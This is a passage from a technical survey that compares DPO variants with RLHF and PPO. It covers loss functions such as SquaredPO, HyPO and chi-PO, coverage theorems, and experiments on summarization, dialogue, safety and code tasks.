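However, the same thing happens to the rejected response. In the running example at β = 0.01, SquaredPO's loss is 0.63 for the model in which the chosen response becomes more likely and 0.44 for the one in which it becomes less likely, because the rejected response has fallen further in the second model. SquaredPO therefore favors the model with displacement, whereas DPO's loss is the same for both.

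A more plausible explanation for SquaredPO's stability is that its loss flattens very early. At β = 0.01, the value in the paper's experiments, making a rejected response 100 times less likely than under the reference model already adds 4.6 to the margin and almost ends training on that pair. DPO would have to make the response 10^200 times less likely for the same effect. SquaredPO also limits gains, since (log t)/t peaks at t = e. A response that is twice as likely as under the reference model gets the same implicit reward as one that is four times as likely, and beyond about 2.7 times the loss pushes the chosen response's probability back down.

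The experiments fit this picture. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, adjusting only a small set of added weights, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the starting model:

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO wins (%) | DPO wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 34.7 |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training, but it barely improved on the starting model. Stopping DPO after one pass worked at least as well, although the researchers did not tune the settings for SquaredPO.

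Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of those that had become less likely after the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a second experiment, with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO. The steady decline under DPO is not universal, but SquaredPO made it less common in both experiments.

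### Do these changes produce better models?

According to Yuan, a 2026 comparison by Li found that none of 20 DPO variants outperformed plain DPO after a Bonferroni correction. This correction divides the usual 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for 20 tests. Without it, about one of 20 variants with no real effect would appear to differ from DPO by chance. The result suggests that any general advantage is small compared with the noise, but some variants may still be better than others, because the correction also makes modest real gains hard to detect.

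A DPO-Shift setting that beats DPO with one model may not do so with another. Yang and colleagues tested 16 choices of k on MT-Bench. Seven scored above DPO with Llama 3-8B and three with Qwen 2-7B, but only two did so with both models. Both changed k gradually between 0.95 and 1, so they were close to DPO. Even the best scores were only about 0.2 points out of 10 above DPO's, on a benchmark of 80 questions.

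The DPO-Shift results also show that making chosen responses more likely does not necessarily improve quality. At a fixed k of 0.95, DPO-Shift had a perplexity of 4.5 on chosen test responses, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean token probability, so the typical token of a chosen response was about four times as likely under DPO-Shift. Yet at this setting its MT-Bench score was slightly lower than DPO's for Llama and the same for Qwen. DPO-Shift won direct comparisons when k was close to 1, but the judge model was given the dataset's reference answer and rewarded similarity to it, which favors any method that keeps the chosen responses likely.

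Mouiche and Bahi's evidence on quality is also limited. With language models as judges, the gated version won all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. The comparisons are not independent, because they used the same 30 prompts. With one judgment per prompt, the standard error of each win rate would be about 9 percentage points. The paper has no results on standard chat benchmarks.

Pang and colleagues report that MixDPO beat DPO and several variants on three benchmarks judged by language models, most clearly on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. MixDPO sorts pairs from easy to hard and changes the loss on near-ties. They found that sorting alone improved DPO, so the SFT stage does not account for the whole gain.

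The strongest results in favor of a modified loss come from MaPPO. Lan and colleagues tested it on seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback prompts and responses that each model generated before this training. MaPPO scored higher than offline DPO in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the win rate rose from 32.0% to 38.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 45.5% to 59.2% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical prompts. The standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 were between 1.0 and 1.7 points, so most of the larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

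But MaPPO also uses a reward model's estimate of how much better the winning response is, whereas DPO uses only which response won. MaPPO's advantage over plain DPO could come from keeping chosen responses likely, from learning less from doubtful comparisons, or from both, and comparing the two methods can't show which.

The ranking of variants also depends on the benchmark. Lan and colleagues tested three other losses, IPO, SimPO and CPO, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the MaPPO coefficient. SimPO replaces the implicit reward with the average log probability per token, and CPO drops the reference model and adds a likelihood term.

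| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.0 | 45.5 | 8.56 |
| IPO | 27.8 | 53.0 | 8.83 |
| SimPO | 25.2 | 64.2 | 9.02 |
| CPO | 32.9 | 47.6 | 8.62 |

SimPO was the best of the four on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench and the worst on AlpacaEval 2. CPO, the only one with an explicit anchor on the chosen response, scored just above DPO on all three benchmarks. These results give little reason to expect a large gain from the anchor alone in general chat, but an anchor may still be valuable where a fall in the chosen response's probability clearly does damage, as in the refusal experiment.

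## What the preference data must cover

None of these losses adds comparisons to the dataset, so whether DPO can match RLHF also depends on which responses the pairs contain. In learning theory, coverage measures how well the distribution that produced the data includes the responses a trained model may give. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF does.

### Two coverage conditions

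Suppose the reference model generated both responses in every pair. If a response is 1,000 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, the trained model will generate it far more often than it appeared in the data. Any error in that response's learned reward will then matter 1,000 times as much as it did in the data.

Global coverage puts a single limit on this ratio for every policy π that training could return, every prompt and every response:

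π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo.

The condition holds, for example, if the reference model gives every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo.

Local coverage sets a limit only for policies near the reference model. Choose a radius ρ. For every policy with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ρ, averaged over prompts,

π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_loc(ρ).

The local constant is never larger than the global one, because it covers fewer policies.

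### From reward error to lost value

Both methods learn a reward r̂ from the pairs. In RLHF it is the reward model, and in DPO it is the implicit reward. Let ε be the average squared error of r̂ over the reference model's responses, and let J(π) be the RLHF objective under the true reward r, including the KL penalty. Let π* be the policy that maximizes J, and π̂ the policy that maximizes the same objective with r̂ in place of r.

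Under the learned reward, π̂ scores at least as well as π*. Any advantage of π* under the true reward must therefore come from errors in r̂:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*(r − r̂) − E_π̂(r − r̂).

The right-hand side averages the error over responses from π* and π̂, while ε averages it over responses from the reference model. Coverage limits how much the error can grow between the two. Song and colleagues compare pairs with one response from each policy, so the average squared error grows by at most C². Taking the square root gives

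DPO: J(π*) − J(π̂) = O(C_glo √ε)

RLHF: J(π*) − J(π̂) = O(C_loc(2R′/β) √ε),

where O hides a constant factor and R′ is a bound on the size of the rewards.

RLHF needs only the local constant because its optimum can't move far from the reference model. The reference model has no KL penalty, so the optimum's gain in average reward over the reference model must be at least as large as its own penalty. If all rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the gain is at most 2R′, so the reverse KL is at most 2R′/β. For R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. DPO has no corresponding limit because its implicit reward is a log ratio, which can be arbitrarily large.

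### A response that the data cannot contain

Song and colleagues prove that the local condition isn't enough for DPO with an example of three responses. With β = 1, it can take these values:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Another policy with the same DPO loss | 0.724 | 0.181 | 0.095 |

At the optimum, the implicit rewards of A and B are 0.47 and −0.92. Lowering both by 0.1 multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, and the remaining probability of 0.095 goes to C. The margin between A and B is still 1.39, so the DPO loss doesn't change. But the reverse KL now includes the term 0.095 × log(0.095/0), which is infinite, so J is −∞.

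The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so lowering both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Lowering both by 5 would give response C, which has zero probability under the reference policy, more than 99% of the probability. RLHF can't return any policy that gives C probability, because its closed-form solution multiplies C's reference probability of zero by the exponential of a finite reward.

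Xu, Fu and colleagues made a similar argument earlier in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They prove that every policy PPO can reach by exactly optimizing a best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimizes it. Their example uses the same reference model and a single comparison, where A beats B. The DPO loss is then zero for any policy that sometimes gives A and never gives B. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore fits the comparison as well as (1, 0, 0), but PPO can return only (1, 0, 0).

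Song and colleagues object that this example requires a judge who always prefers A, which implies an infinite difference in reward. Their own example has finite rewards, and B wins a fifth of its comparisons with A.

Both results show that some policies with a low loss are bad, but not that gradient descent finds them. Xu and colleagues tested whether this happens on a toy problem with eight prompts, eight responses and small networks. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but PPO still gave them low probability. However, their proof also shows that any policy that exploits errors in the reward model is a solution for PPO as well as DPO.

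### Without exact zeros

A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the infinite KL can't occur in a real language model. If the reference probability of C were 10^(−30), the KL of the third policy in the table would be only about 6.4. But the data would still never include C, and the DPO loss would not limit its probability.

For real models, the global constant C_glo is finite but enormous. A 300-token response with a log probability of −300 has a probability of about 10^(−130). If training could return a policy that always produced this response, C_glo would be at least 10^130, and the bound for DPO would be too loose to be useful unless ε were below about 10^(−260).

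The local constant is hardly better. KL averages the log of the ratio, so a policy can give a very rare response some probability without raising KL much. Suppose a policy writes the same 300-token response 6.7% of the time and otherwise follows the reference model. Its KL is about 20, which is within the limit for R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, but its largest ratio is only 15 times smaller than 10^130. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can grow exponentially, but assume that it is reasonably small.

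A bounded reward is enough to protect RLHF against responses that the reference model would practically never write, but not against those that are merely rare. The RLHF optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β)/Z. If r̂ stays between −R′ and R′, this factor is at most exp(2R′/β), however rare the response. At R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 500 million. A response with a reference probability of 10^(−30) therefore stays below 10^(−21). One with a reference probability of 10^(−6) could take almost all the probability if the reward model overrated it.

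The exponential factor fits other results on offline learning. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), earlier analyses of reverse KL that don't account for uncertain rewards need either data that cover all policies or a number of samples that can grow exponentially with 1/β.

RLHF can also fail without the bound on rewards. In another of Song and colleagues' constructions, a response has a reference probability of 1/n⁴, and its learned reward is too high by n. For n = 100, its probability is 10^(−8) and the error is 100, but the average squared error is only 0.0001. At β = 1, the optimal policy for this reward produces the response almost every time, whether the reward comes from DPO or from an unbounded reward model.

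Song and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that practitioners routinely clip or normalize rewards in PPO, while DPO has no similar natural limit. That is reasonable, but it means the theorem distinguishes bounded from unbounded rewards at least as much as online from offline training. They also show that DPO would get the same local guarantee if one could exclude every policy with a KL above 2R′/β beforehand.

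Raheja and Pochhi explain the separation differently, saying that online methods need less coverage because they explore responses missing from the data. But RLHF in the theorem collects no new preference judgments. It uses new samples only to optimize a fixed reward model and apply the KL penalty.

The ratios are also computed separately for each response, so they don't account for generalization. In the earlier example with shared features, comparing A with B was enough to determine the reward of C. A useful bound for a language model would have to measure coverage by what the network learns from related responses, which these theorems don't do.

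### Adding the missing penalty

If the missing KL penalty is the problem, one remedy is to put it back. Song and colleagues do this in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

DPO loss + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

HyPO computes the DPO term from the fixed pairs and estimates the KL term from responses that the current model generates for prompts in the dataset. Training on the KL term makes a response less likely if its log ratio to the reference model is high. These responses need no labels, so HyPO has no reward model or critic. In the three-response example, any positive λ rules out the policy that gives probability to C.

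Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, after one pass through the preference data. GPT-4 judged the summaries of 600 posts, and the results are averages over three runs:

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
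| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and won more often. The gain is clearer for the larger model, since each method's standard deviation was about 2.5 points for the smaller one. HyPO also drifted less from the reference model than DPO when the researchers trained the larger model for five passes.

The results on general chat are harder to interpret. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiment described earlier, HyPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.34 points higher on MT-Bench. But HyPO also used a length penalty in this experiment, so the KL term may not account for the whole improvement. Sampling also slows training, which took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO on the same eight GPUs.

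On TL;DR, HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, though the PPO results came from another paper with a similar set-up. Controlling the KL therefore doesn't seem to explain all of PPO's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit reward.

### Covering only the policy to be matched

A different response is to keep training offline and change the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the requirement to cover many policies with a requirement to cover one. For any policy π′ that the trained model should match, they define

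C(π′) = E_π′( π′(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ),

the average probability ratio over the policy's own responses. The literature calls a guarantee that depends only on this number single-policy concentrability. If π′ always gives a response that the reference model writes half the time, C(π′) is 2. If π′ samples 16 responses from the reference model and returns the best, no ratio exceeds 16, so C(π′) is at most 16.

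The coefficient shows how far one can trust a learned reward outside the data. If d is the error in the learned reward, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π |d| ≤ √( C(π) × E_ref(d²) ).

A policy with a high C(π) may therefore look good only because of errors in the reward. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty about the reward is called pessimism. The χ² divergence is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses. It equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so using it as the penalty directly penalizes a high C(π). Huang and colleagues argue that KL is too weak a penalty because it depends on π/π_ref only through its logarithm.

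Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), uses both penalties. With t for π/π_ref, the combined divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 + t log t. The derivation for f-divergences described earlier then gives the loss

−log σ( β(t⁺ + log t⁺) − β(t⁻ + log t⁻) ),

where t⁺ and t⁻ are the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Huang and colleagues also clip the margin. The χ² part alone wouldn't work in the derivation, because its derivative stays finite as t falls to zero, and the KL part fixes this.

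The extra t in the loss greatly reduces how much the optimal policy can raise a response's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the maximum increase is a factor of about exp(R_max/β) under the KL penalty alone, but only about 1 + R_max/β under the combined penalty. At R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are roughly 22,000 and 11.

The guarantee compares average true rewards, without subtracting a penalty. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the average reward of χPO's policy falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

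V e^(2R_max) √( C(π′) log(|Π|/δ)/n ).

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the model class, V limits the differences between implicit rewards, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. χPO needs about four times as many comparisons to match a policy whose C(π′) is four times as large. The best β depends on C(π′), which is generally unknown. Choosing β without it gives a weaker bound, with C(π′) in place of its square root.

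### An example where the KL penalty fails

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and n comparisons. The values below are for n = 100 and β = 0.1:

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.401 | 0.934 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.596 | 0.029 |
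| D | 0 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.003 | 0.037 |

The learner is given that one of B and C has a reward of 1 and the other 0. There is about a 13% chance that neither appears in any of the 100 comparisons. In that case the data can't show which has the reward of 1, and in this example the learner wrongly assigns it to C. DPO then puts most of the probability on C, and both responses in the data, A and D, become less likely. The average true reward drops from 0.255 under the reference model to 0.20. χPO makes the same error but raises the average to 0.47, close to the 0.5 from always answering A.

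A larger β helps DPO, but not enough, since its best result here is about 0.42, at a β of roughly 0.2. Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate version no β makes DPO competitive. DPO with an added SFT term also fails there. The existing guarantees for that loss require a convex policy class, meaning one that contains every mixture of any two of its policies. Language models of a fixed architecture don't form such a class.

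RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. With the same learned reward and β, its exact optimum is the policy in the DPO column of the table. Sampling new responses from the model would not reveal that C is bad, because the reward model would score C wrongly too.

A KL penalty can still be part of a good offline method. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that single-policy coverage is enough for the KL-regularized objective if the learner also applies pessimism. It also proves a lower bound showing that the number of samples must still grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient. Such methods have been computationally difficult. Song and colleagues note that an earlier pessimistic algorithm for preference data is intractable for language models, whereas χPO changes one line of DPO.

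### What χPO assumes

The χPO loss still allows the probabilities of both responses to rise or fall together. In the running example with β = 1, the loss is 0.026 for the model that raises the chosen response to 0.45 and 0.062 for the model that halves it to 0.15, so it favors the model without displacement. But the second model could also reach 0.026 by lowering the rejected response from 0.01 to about 0.004. When both ratios are far below 1, as they often are for long responses, the added t terms almost vanish and the loss is nearly the same as DPO's.

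The guarantee rules out the worst of these solutions by assuming that, for every policy in the class, the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by at most V. This prevents a policy from giving a very rare response a high probability. Huang and colleagues suggest enforcing the limit by clipping, but the clip in the loss applies only to pairs in the dataset. As with RLHF's bounded reward model, the proof requires the limit to hold even for responses that no one compared.

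The model class must also contain the optimum for the combined penalty, and the judgments must follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have the same kind of guarantee for general preferences. They construct two problems in which the reference model covers the best policy well, yet any algorithm makes a substantial error on at least one, however many comparisons it is given.

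Finally, the proof assumes that the reference model generated the data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is often false. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available. The paper's alternative, PEPO, trains several models on separate parts of the data with a loss close to DPO's. It then favors responses that are likely under all the models, by using the lowest adjusted probability that any of them assigns. Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO that does not require knowing the data distribution, but only in a setting with finitely many prompts and responses and no generalization between them.

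### χPO in practice

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the table gives average win rates over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

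χPO holds up much better when training is long or the penalty is weak, as the theory predicts. But the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so comparing them row by row favors χPO. At each method's best setting, the difference is 0.7 points, well within the noise. On this task, χPO's advantage was that it tolerated bad settings, and DPO with a standard β and a single pass did about as well.

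## Experiments that compare offline DPO with online reinforcement learning

The coverage theorems describe learners that solve their objectives exactly, so we can't use them to work out how large the difference is for a real language model. Several groups have measured it since 2024. DPO and PPO differ in several factors, so each result depends on which of these factors the researchers held equal.

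### PPO and DPO on dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues ran DPO and PPO on two dialogue datasets and two programming datasets. For dialogue, both methods used the same human judgments. They also tested iterative DPO, using a reward model to label the preferences. Unlike Xiong and colleagues, they replaced the reference model with the latest trained model after every round.

With Llama 2 7B and the Anthropic-HH data, the average scores from a reward model not used in training were 0.532 for the SFT model, 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. When GPT-4 compared PPO's and DPO's answers to 100 prompts, PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. That margin is weak evidence, since two equally good models would differ by at least as much about one time in five. The reward scores also favor PPO, but the scoring model may give high scores to features that PPO learned to produce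 from the reward model used to train it.

The second dialogue dataset, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful response as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The helpfulness scores in the table are relative to a model released with the dataset.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness |
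|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses from the dataset | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO from the first SFT model, all pairs | 99.5 | 1.69 |

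DPO's safety rate ranged from 55% to 96%, depending on the starting model and which preference pairs it was trained on. The best offline result came from training only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which fits Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments. PPO did not need the extra SFT or the filtering.

However, the paper's main comparison is between DPO trained on the filtered pairs and PPO trained on all the pairs. An appendix also reports PPO results with both kinds of pair removed. PPO's safety rate (94.9%) and helpfulness (−8.04) were then both worse than DPO's. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned only about safety, so the policy learned to refuse. This test doesn't show that DPO is better on such data, because the two methods apparently started from different SFT models, but it does contradict the paper's claim that PPO won in every case.

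### Programming, where PPO could run the tests

The largest differences were in programming. APPS and CodeContests are collections of competition problems with test cases. The table gives the percentage of problems that Code Llama 34B solved. For each problem, the model had five attempts on APPS, while on CodeContests it wrote 1,000 programs, used the public tests to choose ten, and submitted those to hidden tests.

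| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition level | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| Offline DPO | not reported | not reported | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

Offline DPO often produced meaningless code after one pass through the data. PPO's advantage over SFT depended on model size. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 29.4% of the introductory problems with PPO and 30.0% with SFT.

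In this comparison, PPO and offline DPO learned from different judgments. PPO received a reward of 10 for every new program that passed all the tests and 0 for every other program. Training ran for up to 16 passes through the problems, and the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. On CodeContests, offline DPO trained only on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. PPO's training therefore provided much more information about the programs the model itself was likely to write.

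Iterative DPO on APPS is a closer comparison with PPO, because the model's own programs were labeled with the same tests. The starting model wrote five programs for each problem. If none was correct, a solution from the dataset was used as the chosen response. On hard problems, DPO therefore often compared a program the model had written with one it might never write. This may account for some of the difference between the results of DPO and PPO.

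The starting model also mattered more for DPO than for PPO. With the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO on APPS solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from an SFT model closer to the data. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively, from the same starting models.

### How much depended on the PPO implementation

PPO's results varied widely depending on how Xu and colleagues set it up. They started with a basic version that used batches of 64 responses, then added three changes one at a time.

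| PPO version | Anthropic-HH reward | APPS, introductory (%) | CodeContests, solved in 1,000 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.706 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4 | 21.4 |

A response's advantage is its reward minus the critic's prediction. Normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the size of an update depends less on the scale of the rewards. Larger batches (512 responses by default) make the average update less noisy. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to its starting point.

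On dialogue, even the basic version of PPO scored well above DPO, and the changes added little. On APPS, the basic version scored far below both SFT and iterative DPO, so a researcher who tested only that version would have concluded that DPO was better for code. Earlier academic comparisons may have favored DPO for the same reason, although Xu and colleagues did not rerun those studies.

### Data often matter more than the algorithm

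Later in 2024, Ivison, Wang and colleagues reported a smaller advantage for PPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used the same labeled pairs to train a model directly with DPO and to fit PPO's reward model. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their benchmarks. Its largest gains were 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general domains.

The choice of preference dataset changed some results much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. A larger reward model raised PPO's mathematics scores by up to 5 points but helped little elsewhere. These effects can't be ranked exactly because they are maximums on different benchmarks, and the effect of changing the data depends on how bad the worst dataset is. Still, a team with a fixed budget might gain more from better preference data than from replacing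 DPO with PPO.

Nathan Lambert, a co-author, made the same point about the many variants of the DPO loss in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. He wrote that the differences between algorithms are normally smaller than those between popular preference datasets.

### Changing only the source of the pairs

It is surprising that online training helps when the reward model is trained on the same preference pairs as DPO. Sampling new responses adds no human judgments, and the reward model can't provide more information about people's preferences than those pairs contain. For this reason, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes such training as a form of offline reinforcement learning.

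Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, designed a test that removes the difference in loss. Both arms of the experiment used IPO, the loss with a finite target for the gap between the two log ratios. The experiment had these steps:

1. An 11-billion-parameter preference model learned from human judgments and then relabeled all the pairs. This "golden" model stood in for people from then on.
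2. The offline arm trained a policy on the relabeled pairs.
3. The online arm fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs. At each update the policy wrote two responses to a prompt, the smaller preference model picked the better one, and the policy trained on that pair.
4. The golden model compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed, strong baseline on 2,048 prompts.

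The policies also had 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues compared them at equal reverse KL from the SFT model, but not at equal compute. They matched KL because a policy that moves further from the SFT model has more opportunity both to improve and to exploit errors in its training signal. They tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for offline training but only one setting for online training, which favored the offline method. However, earlier work had already tuned the online setting extensively on the summarization task.

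On four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline policies at the same KL. Their best win rates were also higher on all four, most clearly on summarization and helpfulness. With both online and offline training, win rates first rose and then fell as KL grew, so online training delayed or reduced overoptimization but did not remove it.

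### The same responses in a different order

One possible reason is that an online run includes more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, along with the smaller preference model's labels. Training offline on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting model and all the updates are the same. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again with several settings.

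Shuffling removed most of the benefit on every dataset except open-ended chat. The two runs used the same responses and labels in a different order, so differences in coverage can't explain the result. A pair from late in the online run contains responses that the policy had learned to write by then, but that the SFT model may rarely write. After shuffling, the policy could train on that pair in its first update.

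A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from exactly the current model. The result doesn't contradict the coverage theorems, because they assume the objective is fully solved, and this experiment stopped after a limited number of updates.

The researchers also tested whether the original responses were too poor to learn from. They replaced these responses with pairs written by the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the golden model label the new pairs. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly.

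Tang and colleagues argue that this contradicts existing theory, which they interpret as predicting an improvement on the policy that generated the data. But the closed form shows that the optimum of DPO or IPO is an adjustment of the reference model. If the reference model is much weaker than the policy that generated the data, the formula doesn't guarantee that the trained model will match that policy.

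Two further datasets suggest why these strong responses helped so little. One paired responses from the online policy after 800 steps with responses after 4,000 steps, so the responses differed more in quality, but that did not help either. The other paired responses from the SFT model with responses from the 800-step policy and gave better results, about as good as the original dataset. Apparently, at least one response in each pair had to be close to what the starting model would write.

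### Better classifiers did not write better responses

An offline policy also classifies response pairs, because its implicit reward predicts which response is better. Tang and colleagues asked whether weak classification limited the policy's performance. The separate preference models were more accurate, scoring 70% to 90% on their training data, compared with a peak of about 70% for the offline policies. The preference models also stayed more accurate on pairs from the online run, although their accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data.

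Among the offline policies, higher accuracy on the preference dataset did not correspond to higher win rates. The online policies classified that dataset with slightly below 50% accuracy, yet they generated better responses. This is possible because online training changes the probabilities of responses that the policy is likely to generate, rather than training it to classify a fixed set of pairs. The responses in the fixed pairs soon stop being among those the policy is likely to generate.

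The chosen responses in the original dataset also lost probability in every kind of run, and they lost the most in the offline runs. The online policies still improved, so a fall in probability does not by itself mean that training failed. Offline training seems to have reached much of its classification accuracy by making the rejected responses even less likely than the chosen ones.

The test shows that a policy's own accuracy as a classifier doesn't predict its win rate, but it didn't examine whether online training would still outperform offline training with a less accurate preference model. Later experiments found that the preference model's accuracy matters a great deal.

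### A different loss and larger policies

Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better response of each pair to test whether the comparison between chosen and rejected responses caused the problem. Online training still did better on most datasets, though not on open-ended chat. This time, training on the shuffled online pairs did about as well as the online run.

The order of the data therefore mattered under IPO but hardly at all under SFT. One plausible reason is that IPO pushes down the probability of rejected responses. SFT on a response from far outside the current distribution teaches the model to write that response. IPO can satisfy its target on such a pair by making both responses even less likely, which teaches the model little about what to write instead. This would link the advantage of online training to likelihood displacement, but the experiment did not test this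 directly.

The difference remained with larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. As the models grew, training on the shuffled data came closer to online training on two of three tasks. Ordinary offline training also came closer, but more slowly. The preference model kept its original size, so the experiments didn't test what happens when every part of the system grows. Tang and colleagues used T5 models, which are older and smaller than those in current use.

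### When good responses are rare under the starting model

Tajwar and colleagues asked when new samples should help. They compared several kinds of training on simple problems with a few possible outputs, synthetic language tasks, and the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback datasets. They concluded that whether new samples help depends on where the best responses lie relative to the reference model.

If the reference model already gives the best responses high probability, offline supervised training can work well and may not require new samples or explicitly lowering the probability of bad responses. New samples generally help when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. Explicitly lowering the probability of bad responses also helps when the preference data differ from what the reference model usually produces.

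Suppose the best answers to a prompt are much longer than the model's usual ones. A fixed dataset sampled from that model contains few long answers. In online training, some samples are a little longer than average and score better, so the model becomes more likely to write long answers, and its next samples are longer still. After repeated rounds, the model can write answers of a length that its first samples almost never reached. But the reward model must score these longer answers accurately, even though it was trained on the same mostly short answers.

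Tajwar and colleagues use "negative gradient" to mean a term in the training objective that pushes down the probability of a response. DPO applies it to rejected responses, and PPO applies it to responses that score below the baseline. SFT on the better responses has no such term.

In the experiments, new samples and negative gradients each helped, and their benefits could add up. The proposed theoretical explanation is that both can make training mode-seeking, meaning it quickly concentrates probability on some of the good responses. Supervised training is mode-covering. It trains the model to raise the probability of all the good responses in the data, so it moves less probability to any one group. The downward push from negative gradients, which causes displacement in some datasets, can therefore be useful in others.

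This account fits some of the other 2024 results. Xu and colleagues found that PPO helped most on hard programming problems, where correct programs are rare under the starting model. Tang and colleagues found the smallest benefit from online training on open-ended chat and harmlessness, but they didn't measure how likely the best responses were under their starting model.

### New responses or a separate preference model

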